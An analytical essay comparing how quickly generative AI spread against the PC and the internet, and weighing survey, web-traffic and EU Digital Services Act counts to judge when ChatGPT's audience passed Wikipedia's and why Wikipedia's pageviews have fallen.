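| Technology | Use by the population | Use at work, share of workers |
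|---|---|---|
| PC, from 1981 | 20% after 3 years, 70% after 22 | 25% after 3 years, 37% after 8, 46% after 12 |
| Internet, from 1995 | 20% after 2 years, 60% after 7 | 16% after 2 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI, from 2022 | 45% after 2 years, 62% after 3½ | 33% after 2 years, 45% after 3½ |

Generative AI took half as long as the internet to reach about 60% of the population. At work, it took three and a half years to reach the level that the PC reached in twelve. These figures cover all generative AI, but ChatGPT was the most common product, used by 28% of all respondents in the 2024 survey rounds, compared with 17% for Gemini. ChatGPT alone was therefore already more widely used than the internet was at two years.

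The comparison with the PC depends partly on the order of the survey questions. Until August 2025 the survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. Some may have guessed that a "no" would shorten the survey. That month, Bick and colleagues randomly gave half the sample a version that asked about use first. Awareness was 88.4% in that version and 79.6% in the old one, and reported use was higher too. The researchers then reweighted the 2024 answers, which added five to six percentage points. Their working paper had put overall use in late 2024 at 39.6% and found that generative AI was spreading at work as fast as the PC had. The published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, puts overall use at 45% and finds that generative AI spread faster than the PC at work as well. The finding about work was therefore not very secure in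 2024, but later survey rounds have made it much more so.

The starting dates matter more. Bick and colleagues note that they chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and starting there makes the PC's spread look even slower. Esposito and Zhang count from the "first usable product". For the PC they use the 1977 computers, and for generative AI they use GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in February 2019. By that count generative AI is seven years old, and its 45% adoption at work is about what the internet had reached at a similar age. They call the pace "fast but not without precedent". GPT-2 seems too early to me as a counterpart to the Apple II, since hardly anyone outside research used it.

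Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The 49% includes people over 65, only 23% of whom use chatbots. Weighting Pew's younger age groups by their approximate size gives about 56% for adults under 65, close to the 58% that Bick and colleagues found in the same quarter.

The quarterly figures also show that the spread has not followed a simple S-curve. The logistic curve that passes through the 2024 and 2026 totals, with a ceiling of 100%, has a k of about 0.4. Extended backwards, it implies that 29% of working-age Americans were already using generative AI the day ChatGPT came out, which is far too high. A ceiling of 70% still gives 21%. Use must have jumped in the first two years and grown more slowly since, as one would expect if a large group could start at once and the rest needed more persuading.

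### Trying it, using it weekly and hours of use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the first version of the Bick paper a "hype case study". He objected that the paper's 40% figure for AI use would count someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month, and that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours by the paper's own estimate (Fortune, 2024).

The survey's details partly support him. In the 2024 rounds, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI, including 7.3% who had not used it in the previous week and 23.1% who had used it on some days that week. In the November round, 45% of the some-days group had used it on exactly one day. If the same share applies to that group across the 2024 rounds, close to half of all users had used it on at most one day in the previous week.

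Use has since become more regular. By May 2026, nearly 90% of users used the tools weekly and a quarter used them daily, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Since 62% of working-age adults were users, about 56% of all working-age adults used the tools weekly and 15% used them daily.

The share of work hours that involve generative AI is much smaller. The published paper estimates that in late 2024 generative AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours, or between 24 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker, including those who never use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share does not pass 70% for any single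 job task.

Both the 1984 survey and the recent ones asked a yes-or-no question, so the numbers of PC and generative AI users can be fairly compared. But the older surveys did not record hours of use, and a secretary who typed on a computer all day and a manager who asks ChatGPT for one email each count as one user. Generative AI has reached people faster than the PC did, but it is unknown whether its share of working time has also grown faster.

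### ChatGPT itself or the devices people already had

Free access on existing devices explains much of the speed. The best evidence is the difference between home and work use in the 2024 working paper. At work, the employer paid for the computer, so neither technology cost the worker anything, and use was similar, with 27% using generative AI after two years and 25% using the PC after three. At home, where a family had to buy the PC, only 5% used one, compared with 34% who used generative AI outside work. The later correction raised the figure for work, which weakens the contrast but does not remove it. A home computer in 1984 also did less for a family than an office computer did for a firm, so home use would have been low at any price.

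Anthropic (2025), which makes the rival assistant Claude, attributes the speed of adoption to usefulness, existing digital infrastructure, and the fact that people only have to type or speak. Only the infrastructure is entirely separate from the product.

Free access can't be the whole explanation, because almost every competitor had it too. Snapchat was free and ran on phones people already owned, but it took at least three years to reach 100 million users. Meta released a free web chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to Americans in August 2022, but it never attracted a large audience. ChatGPT also grew with little advance promotion from OpenAI and without the direct benefit that Facebook and Instagram users get when their friends join.

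Counting only paying customers excludes people who use the free version of ChatGPT. Four years after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying customers, including businesses. Netflix's streaming service took 3,910 days, or almost eleven years, to reach 100 million subscribers, by AI Impacts' count. The comparison favours ChatGPT, because Netflix started in one country when far fewer people were online, and the free ChatGPT works as a permanent trial for the paid one. Still, easier access alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly seven years.

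Because people already had internet access, a product could reach 100 million users within weeks, as Pokémon GO had done six years earlier. That access does not explain why people chose ChatGPT over other free services, or why its audience kept growing when the Threads audience shrank. ChatGPT's later user totals are better evidence on those questions than its growth in the first two months.

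## Comparing ChatGPT's audience with Wikipedia's

ChatGPT now leads Wikipedia on every measure of audience that covers them both. It took the lead sometime between 2023 and late 2025, depending on the measure. A survey gives the earliest date, the two organisations' own counts for the European Union give the latest, and estimates of website visits fall in between.

### The survey that put ChatGPT ahead in 2023

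In the spring of 2025, a chart spread on Reddit that compared the share of internet users who visited ChatGPT with the share who visited Wikipedia. It showed ChatGPT passing Wikipedia less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Tangermann reports in *Terrifying Survey Claims ChatGPT Has Overtaken Wikipedia* that the data came from GWI, a British market research company that surveys internet users worldwide. GWI left out China because the authorities there ban many of the services in question.

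The early date doesn't fit with other counts. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so ChatGPT's monthly audience was perhaps 200 million. The Wikimedia Foundation estimated that Wikipedia had about 151 million monthly users in the European Union alone from February to July 2023. For ChatGPT to have been ahead, Wikipedia would have needed fewer than 50 million readers in the rest of the world outside China, including the United States, India, Japan and Brazil. The Foundation's estimate may be too high, but even if it was double the true number, Wikipedia would have needed fewer than about 125 million readers in those countries.

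GWI's growth rate is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's counts. Chris Beer, a data journalist at GWI, told Tangermann that ChatGPT's users rose 36% between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, but OpenAI's weekly count had already doubled by August 2024. GWI's slower growth would result if its first estimate was too high, although survey estimates of how many people use a service at all often grow more slowly than weekly counts.

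The most likely explanation is that people remember using ChatGPT better than they remember using Wikipedia. They choose to open ChatGPT, but someone who reaches a Wikipedia article through Google may remember only having googled something. If so, GWI's chart shows which services people think they use, but little about how often they use them.

### Website visits

Similarweb's estimates give a later date for ChatGPT passing Wikipedia. Its *ChatGPT Topped 3 Billion Visits in September* (2024) lists 3.8 billion worldwide visits to Wikipedia that month and 3.1 billion to ChatGPT, then the eleventh most visited site. By the spring of 2025, according to Tangermann, Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT had just over 4.5 billion visits a month and ranked it two places above Wikipedia.

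If the later figure is for March, ChatGPT's visits grew by about 6.4% a month over that half-year. At that pace they would have reached 3.8 billion in a little over three months, around the turn of the year. If Wikipedia had 10% more visits than Similarweb estimated, ChatGPT would have passed it in February 2025, and if it had 10% fewer, in early November 2024. Two tools measuring the same site can differ by more than 10%.

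Wikipedia's decline only partly explains why ChatGPT passed it in monthly visits. In his personal essay *Wikipedia at 25: A Wake-Up Call* (2026), Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, cites Similarweb data showing that Wikipedia lost 1.1 billion monthly visits, or 23%, between 2022 and 2025. That implies a fall from about 4.8 billion to 3.7 billion. If Wikipedia had stayed at 4.8 billion, ChatGPT would have passed it in about April 2025, only three or four months later than it did.

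Voronoi, a site for sharing charts, reported that ChatGPT had overtaken Wikipedia in the United States by April 2025. Similarweb put ChatGPT's American visits at 780 million that month, up from 443 million the previous September. ChatGPT probably overtook Wikipedia later in the United States than worldwide because its audience is so international. Americans made only about 14% of its visits in September 2024, and Beer says that GWI finds the highest adoption in countries such as Kenya, India and Brazil.

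Month-to-month changes are weak evidence about either site. Similarweb's figures show that visits to ChatGPT rose 13% from March to April 2025, while visits to Wikipedia fell 6.1%, the sharpest fall among the ten largest sites. Social Media Today reported Visual Capitalist's suggestion that the fall might reflect competition from AI tools. But April is one day shorter than March, which alone lowers a monthly total by about 3%. Wikipedia's visits per day fell by about 3%, which the Easter holidays could explain.

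Since 2025 ChatGPT has kept its lead, though the estimators disagree about its size.

| Period | ChatGPT, visits a month | Wikipedia, visits a month | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3.1 billion | 3.8 billion | Similarweb |
| Late summer 2025 | nearly 6 billion | about 3.7 billion (the 2025 level) | Similarweb |
| January 2026 | 5.5 billion | 4.3 billion | Semrush |
| July 2025 to June 2026, average | 5.5 billion | 4.4 billion | Semrush and Ahrefs |

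The ChatGPT figure for 2025 comes from Axios (2025) and the January figures from BOL News' *Most visited websites in 2026 so far revealed* (2026). The last row shows one-twelfth of the yearly totals in Voronoi's *Top 20 Most Visited Websites in the World* (2026), which are 65.85 billion visits for ChatGPT and 52.85 billion for Wikipedia. ChatGPT's lead is about 60% in Similarweb's data and 25% in the data from Semrush and Ahrefs, which sell search marketing tools. Taking ChatGPT's number from one source and Wikipedia's from the other gives a lead of roughly 35% to 50%.

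ChatGPT's web traffic may have stopped growing worldwide. tbreak reports 5.32 billion visits for June 2026, slightly below the average for the preceding year, though OpenAI's count of users rose over the same period. But in the United States, ChatGPT's traffic grew 48% in a year, according to *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic over the past year* (Jarboe, 2026). June is a slow month for a product that many students use, and the flat worldwide total may also reflect people moving to the app.

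### Apps, sessions and pageviews

Similarweb's website visit counts exclude app use, which it estimates separately. In September 2024, worldwide use of ChatGPT's Android app was up 249% from a year earlier, while visits to the website were up 112%. Website visits alone therefore understate both ChatGPT's size and its growth. If app sessions had equaled 23% of its web visits, ChatGPT would have matched Wikipedia that September, months before its web visits passed Wikipedia's. The required share would be slightly higher if Wikipedia's own app use were counted.

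Counting visits favours ChatGPT in another way, because people open it for many things that an encyclopedia doesn't do. ChatGPT had 65.85 billion visits in the year to June 2026, and Wikipedia had 52.85 billion. If every Wikipedia visit was an attempt to look something up, ChatGPT received more look-ups only if more than about 80% of its visits were for that purpose. The true share must be much lower, because people also use it to draft emails, write code and practise languages. But visits can also undercount ChatGPT's look-ups, because one conversation can contain several questions and some people use the app. We therefore can't tell from visits which service answers more factual questions.

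Comparing Wikipedia's pageviews with ChatGPT's visits is also misleading. A Wikimedia spokesperson told Tangermann that Wikipedia had about 15 billion pageviews a month, about four for every visit in Similarweb's estimate. Much of the gap exists because people open several articles in one visit, and app reading and programs disguised as human readers add to it. Comparing the 15 billion pageviews with ChatGPT's 4.5 billion visits makes Wikipedia look three times as large as ChatGPT, when it already had fewer visits.

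### Counts under European law

User counts published under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) come closer to following a common rule. The law requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU every six months. Services with at least 45 million such users, about a tenth of the EU's population, can be designated as "very large" and take on extra duties.

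The European Commission's list of these services gives 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT and 151.1 million for Wikipedia, but the two figures come from different years. Wikipedia's matches its count for February to July 2023. ChatGPT's is already out of date, as OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September 2026.

OpenAI's figures cover only ChatGPT Search.

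| Six months ending | ChatGPT Search, average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| About autumn 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Probably March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The two earliest figures come from Search Engine Land and the third from The Star's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Growth was fastest just after OpenAI introduced the feature and has slowed since. The increase was 79 million between the second and third figures and about 27 million between the last two.

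Each figure is an average over half a year, so it best describes the middle of that period. If ChatGPT Search grew steadily between the third and fourth figures, it reached 151.1 million in late November 2025. If Wikipedia's European audience had shrunk by 8% since 2023, ChatGPT Search would have passed it in late September instead. Both dates are almost a year after ChatGPT passed Wikipedia in worldwide visits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that search users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users in the EU, so ChatGPT as a whole must have passed Wikipedia there earlier.

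The law defines active users broadly. According to Apple's *European DSA Recipients of Services Report*, a person becomes an active user of an online platform such as Wikipedia by engaging with it once, and viewing a page is enough. On a search engine, the person has to submit a query and see results. Someone who uses either service once a month counts the same as someone who uses it every hour. Under the law's preamble, platforms should not count people who only come across their content through a search engine's links or index. So a person in Lyon who reads a sentence from Wikipedia on Google's results page without clicking counts as a user of Google Search but not of Wikipedia.

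The two organisations also measure differently, since Wikimedia had to estimate its number of readers from device counts, while OpenAI has logins and cookies. OpenAI warns against relying on its average for any purpose other than legal compliance. The Commission publishes both numbers as the providers reported them and does not endorse their methods. Even so, these are the best figures for comparing how many people use each service, because the same law defines who counts and both organisations must answer to a regulator for what they report.

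For some time it was unclear whether the Digital Services Act's rules for search engines applied to ChatGPT. The law describes a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and a chatbot may answer without searching anything. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the European Commission should consider what the service does for its users rather than whether it returns a list of links. The Commission was still assessing the question in April 2026. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web.

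The designation could eventually improve the evidence. Its extra obligations, which begin to apply in January 2027, include giving approved outside researchers access to data for studies of the service's risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine think those risks include the effect of ChatGPT's citations on publishers. Such a study could measure how often ChatGPT sends its European users to Wikipedia, which only OpenAI can do now, from its own logs. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

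### Wikipedia and ChatGPT at the same age

ChatGPT was two or three years old when it passed Wikipedia, which was about 24. Comparing the two at the same age is harder because no continuous record of Wikipedia's early audience exists. Pew Research Center starts its series of Wikipedia's page views in 2015, partly because the method of counting them changed. For Wikipedia's first years, the usable records cover edits and new accounts.

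Henner calculates that between 2001 and 2007 Wikipedia's edits grew by 238% a year and its registrations by 451%, while the number of internet users grew by 18%. If these are compound rates, edits increased about 1,500-fold over six years, registrations about 28,000-fold and internet users 2.7-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users grew twelvefold between November 2023 and September 2026, or about 136% a year.

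Wikipedia's percentages are larger mainly because it started from almost nothing. If ChatGPT's first million registered users had grown by 451% a year, the total would have passed five billion in five years, leaving no more internet users to sign up. Registration also means something different on Wikipedia, where people can read without an account and many register to edit.

The number of people online limited Wikipedia more than it limits ChatGPT. Assuming 18% annual growth up to the 1.6 billion internet users of 2008, about 500 million people were online in 2001, and between 800 million and a billion in January 2005, when Wikipedia turned four. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users as ChatGPT turns four. Wikipedia could not have matched that in 2005 even if everyone on the internet had read it every week. ChatGPT's weekly users are about 20% of the roughly six billion people now online.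 Wikipedia would have needed 160 to 200 million weekly readers in early 2005 to reach the same share, and there is no good record of whether it came close.

Volunteers also had to write Wikipedia's articles before it could have many readers. In January 2001, for example, it had no article on Stromboli for a search engine to send people to. As the encyclopedia grew, some readers who noticed an error or a gap became volunteers by fixing it, and the improved articles drew more readers. Henner calls this route Wikipedia's most successful way of recruiting contributors.

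The early growth rates fit that order of events. If registrations grew 28,000-fold while edits grew 1,500-fold, the number of edits per new account fell to about a nineteenth of its starting level. A small group apparently did much of the early writing, and many more people came once there was something to read. Part of the fall could have other causes, such as people registering but never editing. The rates are also averages over years that probably differed a lot.

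ChatGPT had no such period in public. OpenAI had already trained its model on a vast collection of text, including Wikipedia articles that volunteers had written over 21 years, so its first users could ask about almost any subject, though the answers might be wrong. ChatGPT could also grow to a million users without contributions from any of them, as long as OpenAI had enough computers to run the model. Wikipedia still needs some of its readers to become editors, so when someone asks ChatGPT about Stromboli instead of opening the article, Wikipedia also loses a person who might have corrected it.

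## Reading Wikipedia's traffic record

Outside estimators agree that Wikipedia's website gets fewer visits than it did in 2022. Wikimedia's own logs are a more direct record of reading, and anyone can query them. They show human pageviews staying within a fairly narrow range from 2016 to 2024, then dropping in 2025. But the Wikimedia Foundation changed its rules for distinguishing human readers from automated programs in 2020 and again in 2025, both times near a turning point in the series.

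### Ten years of pageviews

Henner gives totals of 194 billion human pageviews for 2016, 192 billion for 2021 and 177 billion for 2025, and an index for the years between. The table converts his index to billions, so its figures for those other years are accurate to about one billion.

| Year | Human pageviews (billions) | Events that affect the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 194 | Disguised bots still count as people |
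| 2017 | 190 | |
| 2018 | 190 | |
| 2019 | 194 | |
| 2020 | 200 | Pandemic; first filter for disguised bots starts on 29 April |
| 2021 | 192 | Wikimedia loses some pageview data from June |
| 2022 | 182 | Data loss ends in January; ChatGPT appears on 30 November |
| 2023 | 190 | |
| 2024 | 188 | |
| 2025 | 177 | Stricter bot filter applies from March |

The totals average 190 billion a year across all of Wikimedia's sites, including the dictionary Wiktionary. Nearly all of that traffic goes to Wikipedia, and the analysis by Seets and colleagues implies about 185 billion a year for Wikipedia alone.

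Henner wrote the essay with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and one commenter suspected that Claude had made up the data in the charts. The 2016 total, at least, is consistent with figures from Movement Insights, an analytics team at Wikimedia, which gives an average of 16.0 billion views a month for the year to June 2016, or 192 billion in total.

The 2025 total is less certain because Henner's data stopped before the year ended. If 177 billion were the sum of eleven months, the full year would come to about 193 billion and traffic would not have fallen. But the Foundation measured a fall of about 8% from March to August, so views in the other six months would have had to rise by about 13% to reach that total. The 177 billion is more likely an estimate for the whole year.

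In early April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, people opened 673 million Wikipedia pages in a single day, the most in five years. Henner puts the rise for the month at 25%, but the total for 2020 was only about 3% above 2019.

Henner writes that the decline has accelerated since 2022, but his own index rises four points in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. The last yearly total before ChatGPT, 182 billion views, was lower than the totals for the next two years. In the yearly figures, the whole decline came in 2025, when views fell 6% to the lowest level of the decade.

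### How Wikimedia separates people from programs

On 29 April 2020, Wikimedia began using heuristics to detect bots that don't identify themselves. Until then, it had counted their traffic as human. The pandemic peak was counted the old way and the following months the new way, so the data exaggerate how quickly readers left.

The old rule missed many bot requests. Before the change, engineers wrote on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public software tracker, that bots officially made about 20% of requests but that the true share was probably "as much as 5-8% higher". As an example, they cited large, sharp spikes in views of the article on the line shaft, a rotating rod that once drove factory machines.

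Seets and colleagues' list of each month's most-viewed English articles contains stranger cases. The article on AMGTV, a small American television network, led in September and October 2016, with 8.4 million and 9.6 million views. The page for an image file, the logo of the British channel ITVBe, led in January 2018. Both pages remained after Seets and colleagues removed those with suspicious mobile shares, but probably neither had millions of interested readers.

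The total for 2016 therefore includes views that Wikimedia would now discard. If bots made 25% to 28% of requests instead of 20%, the 194 billion views from people fall to between 175 and 182 billion. The 2025 total lies inside that range. The estimate describes the years just before the change, and undetected bots may have made a smaller share of requests in 2016. Even so, traffic from people may have barely fallen since then.

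Movement Insights instead handles the break by leaving automated views in and removing only the crawlers that identify themselves. Its average rose 21%, from 16.0 billion views a month in the year to June 2016 to 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024, while Henner's human total fell 3% between 2016 and 2024. Both series come from the same logs, and they match in 2016 because nobody had yet separated automated views from human ones. The gap between them grew from roughly 15 billion views in the year to June 2021 to roughly 44 billion three years later, so the traffic that the filter catches nearly tripled.

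Seets and colleagues' figure of 88 billion automated views in 2025 also includes the crawlers that identify themselves. That is about a third of all views. The Wikimedia Foundation's slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* put the share at 35% and attribute 65% of the most expensive traffic to bots. People mostly request popular pages, which nearby servers store temporarily. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the main data centre has to supply.

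The filter still misses some programs. In a check of the Dutch Wiktionary, the suspicious "readers" all used Chrome on desktop computers and came mainly from the Netherlands, Belgium and Singapore. Their visits rose and fell in step with traffic that the filter had already caught. Wikimedia staff concluded that most of these requests had escaped the filter, probably because they came from many addresses and appeared to come from many different devices. The mobile share that Seets and colleagues checked is a useful test for a single article too, because mobile views on English Wikipedia normally match or exceed desktop views.

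### The readers from Brazil

In the spring of 2025, the Foundation saw no significant drop in reading. Around May, traffic became unusually high. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025) traces the spike to Brazil. The visitors looked human, but the Foundation investigated and found bots built to evade detection.

The Foundation then updated its detection rules and used them to reclassify traffic from March to August 2025. Removing the newly detected views revealed the 8% fall from the same months of 2024. Marshall Miller, a senior director of product at the Foundation, announced the result in October, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* (2025). If the uncorrected count had been level with 2024, the revision removed about 1.25 billion views a month.

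Some traffic surges come from human readers rather than bots. In its slides, the Foundation gives the example of 8 May 2025, the day Pope Leo XIV was elected. The article about him had 13.8 million views that month.

The 8% fall is uncertain because the Foundation reclassified the 2025 months but apparently left the 2024 months under the older rules. If 2% of the "human" views in 2024 came from the same kind of disguised bot, the real fall was about 6%. If the share was 5%, the real fall was about 3%. Bots that still escape the new rules in 2025 can also hide part of the fall. Miller cautioned that changes in bot detection make comparisons over time difficult.

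Weekly pageviews also fell 6% between 2024 and 2025 across the publishers that the analytics company Chartbeat measures, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Axios considers this normal for a year with fewer elections and a different news cycle. Wikipedia's decline was only two percentage points larger, although Chartbeat's customers are mostly news sites and an encyclopedia should depend less on the news.

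### Cleopatra and views without interest

Views by people, as well as bots, can overstate how often someone wanted to read an article. Cleopatra was Google's example query for its voice assistant. The article on her was the most-viewed page on Wikipedia in 2022, according to a London School of Economics blog post that Seets and colleagues cite. People trying out the assistant presumably used the example query and landed on the article.

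Bot filters would not remove these views, because real people loaded the page. Wikimedia's official rankings also leave out the articles on YouTube and Facebook, whose readers were probably trying to reach those sites. Without that exclusion, the YouTube article would have been the most viewed on English Wikipedia in January 2024, with 9.5 million views.

Such cases distort rankings much more than totals. The largest monthly figure for any article in Seets and colleagues' list is 39 million views, for Charlie Kirk in September 2025, which is only about a quarter of one percent of a month's views across all Wikimedia sites. A single suggested question can make Cleopatra look like the year's most popular subject, but it can't change Wikipedia's total traffic by several percent.

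### Why the falls are 8%, 9% and 23%

People cite all three figures as the decline in Wikipedia's traffic. The 23% that Henner cites comes from *Digital 2025* (2025), an analysis by the chief analyst of the reference site DataReportal. It compares Similarweb's estimates of 165 million visits a day in March 2022 and 128 million in March 2025. Semrush found a smaller fall over the same three years.

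| Fall | Who counted | Unit | Period | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Wikimedia Foundation | Human pageviews | March–August 2025 against the same months of 2024 | Stricter bot filter in the second year only |
| 9% | Henner, from Wikimedia's statistics | Human pageviews | 2016 to 2025 | No filter for disguised bots in 2016 |
| 23% | Similarweb, via DataReportal | Website visits | March 2022 to March 2025 | Estimate from a sample |
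| 14% | Semrush, via DataReportal | Website visits | March 2022 to March 2025 | Estimate from a sample |

The 8% and 9% figures are close only by coincidence. One covers a single year and the other covers nine, so they would not be comparable even if the Foundation had kept one filter throughout. Because traffic rises and falls, the size of the decline depends heavily on the start year. By Henner's totals, traffic in 2025 was 12% lower than in 2020, 8% lower than in 2021, 3% lower than in 2022 and 6% lower than in 2024.

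The 23% fall in Similarweb's estimated visits is harder to explain when the dates are matched, because Wikimedia's human pageviews fell by only about 3% from 2022 to 2025. Part of the gap comes from comparing visits with pageviews. In 2022, Wikimedia counted about three human pageviews for each visit that Similarweb estimated. DataReportal attributes 96% of the lost visits to search engines, and many of those visitors probably wanted one fact and read one page. If every lost visit had consisted of a single page, losing 1.16 billion visits a month would have cut the 15.2 billion monthly pageviews by about 8%.

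That leaves a gap of about five points. Disguised bots could explain it if they made up about 9 billion, or 5%, of the 177 billion "human" views in 2025. The engineers suspected at least that share before 2020, but the figure is a guess, and errors in Similarweb's estimates could explain the gap just as well. The two periods also hardly overlap, since Similarweb's ends in the month the Foundation's begins.

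Similarweb and Semrush both estimate that Wikipedia lost between 1.1 and 1.2 billion visits a month. This is a 23% decline in Similarweb's data but only 14% in Semrush's, because Semrush starts from 263 million visits a day instead of 165 million.

In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) estimates 1.5 billion monthly readers, using devices as a proxy for people. That is 9% below one device average for 2020 (1.65 billion) and 27% below another, conflicting one (2.06 billion).

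### Languages, subjects and devices

No edition other than English has had more than 7% of Wikipedia's views since 2015, so the total mostly reflects English, where views have fallen less than in the other large editions. *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) compares average monthly views in 2016–2019 with those in the year to March 2026, for 5,000 articles sampled from an editors' list of the most important subjects. It covers the English, Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese and Arabic editions. Views of these articles fell 26% across the eight editions combined and 15% in English. They fell most in Spanish and Portuguese, by more than half.

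Because the baseline years come before the first bot filter, these figures overstate the fall. If the engineers' estimate applies evenly to all articles, the English fall shrinks from 15% to between 6% and 9%. The correction is far too small to account for the losses in Spanish and Portuguese.

Losses varied even more by subject than by language. Views of articles on mathematics, the physical sciences and technology fell by between 43% and 85%, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages. Subjects ranked in nearly the same order in every edition, which suggests that the cause depends on the kind of question people have, and much less on how well each language's volunteers maintain their articles. Maintenance had some effect. In English, the most recently edited tenth of the articles lost 7% of their views and the least recently edited tenth lost 34%, but in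 Japanese the two groups differed by only one percentage point.

Villa's earlier post, *Career articles on Wikipedia* (2026), gives a better idea of the timing. Views of about 3,500 English articles on occupations rose during the pandemic, drifted down from 2022 to 2024, then dropped sharply in 2025. The 106 most popular articles had 20.9% fewer views in the year to March 2026 than in the year before. The new bot filter also took effect in March 2025, so part of that drop is probably due to a change in counting. A few articles also changed names. Views of "Software developer" appear to have fallen by 95%, but views of "Programmer" more than doubled, probably because some of the same readers now end up there.

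*Wikipedia pageviews in R* (Loess, 2026) avoids the naming problem by using only titles that have stayed the same since 2015. The 45 articles it tracks, which cover an introductory statistics course, now get less than half the human views they got four years ago. Both counts come after the 2020 filter, and the 2025 revision is too small to explain a loss of half. This is the clearest evidence here that readers left some parts of Wikipedia, though 45 statistics articles are hardly typical of the whole site.

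The loss is also concentrated on desktop computers. According to Henner, the mobile share of English Wikipedia's traffic rose from 62% in 2016 to 68% in 2021 and 74% in 2025, with similar shares in other large editions. Applying those shares to the totals for all Wikimedia sites gives this estimate:

| Year | Mobile views (billions) | Desktop views (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 120 | 74 |
| 2021 | 131 | 61 |
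| 2025 | 131 | 46 |

Desktop views fell by 38% from 2016 and mobile views rose by 9%. If all the hidden bots of 2016 had posed as desktop computers, as the Dutch ones did, desktop views by real people would have fallen by between 16% and 26%. Semrush estimates that only 23% or 24% of visits to Wikipedia are mobile. This is so far from Wikimedia's own figure that Semrush's breakdown by device is not usable.

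*The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)*, an older essay, found falling traffic in populous countries as far back as 2010, but its data left out the mobile site. A reader who switched from a laptop to a phone was no longer counted. Wikimedia began publishing a count that included mobile pages in September 2014.

### How much traffic comes from search

Search engines bring most of Wikipedia's readers, though estimates of the share vary. The Foundation's plan says nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google. DataReportal's figures imply a share for all search engines of 89% in Similarweb's data and about 61% in Semrush's. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, cites industry reports of 70% to 80%.

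The estimators agree better on the trend. Similarweb estimates that visits from search fell 23%, from 4.61 billion in March 2022 to 3.53 billion in March 2025. Direct visits, which include those from people who type Wikipedia's address, fell only 12%, from 373 million to 326 million. Semrush estimates that search visits fell 26% from January 2022 while direct visits stayed about level. People who set out to use Wikipedia mostly still do, and those who stopped visiting are people who used to come across it in search results.

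### What could have caused the fall

Several explanations could account for fewer visits from search, and they predict different dates.

| Explanation | When views should fall | Where they should fall most |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots such as ChatGPT | After November 2022, and faster as the audience grows | Questions that a chatbot can answer in full |
| Google's AI Overviews | From May 2024, first in the United States | Visits from search to English articles |
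| Older answers on the results page | Gradually, from well before 2022 | Searches for a single fact |
| Google ranking other sites higher | When the rankings change | Visits from search |
| Social video | Gradually, over many years | Young readers and subjects that suit video |
| New internet users going elsewhere | Never, because only Wikipedia's share falls | Countries where many people have recently come online |

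Google was answering questions on its results page long before it had AI Overviews. DataReportal describes a 2025 search for the capital of Scotland in which the first screen showed "Edinburgh" in large text, a panel of facts, related questions and a row of YouTube videos, with the link to Wikipedia further down. According to both Similarweb and Semrush, more than half of Wikipedia's loss in search visits came before ChatGPT's release. That timing is consistent with the older features having caused the loss, and it rules out ChatGPT as the original cause. But it conflicts with Wikimedia's pageviews, which were higher in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

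DataReportal suspects that Wikipedia lost visits because Google increasingly favors Reddit, a discussion site. Reddit gained 1.12 billion monthly visits in the same three years in which Wikipedia lost 1.16 billion, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for content to train its AI. But the similar totals are not evidence that the same searches moved from Wikipedia to Reddit. The number of Reddit pages among Google's top 100 results nearly doubled between May 2023 and January 2024, after most of the fall in Wikipedia's search visits. Competing encyclopedias also lost visits, including Britannica, whose visits fell by 32%.

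Miller blames social platforms as well as AI, and Henner thinks younger people scroll through short pieces of content instead of searching for articles. But in the GWI survey that DataReportal uses, younger people are among the heaviest users of search engines, and the share of all adults who use one each month has stayed fairly stable at about 81%. If people had swapped reading for short videos, biographies should also have lost at least as much traffic as mathematics. In Villa's sample, however, biographies held up well, while mathematics was among the subjects that lost the most. AI answers and older answer boxes explain that pattern better, since they can easily give a definition or formula in a few lines.

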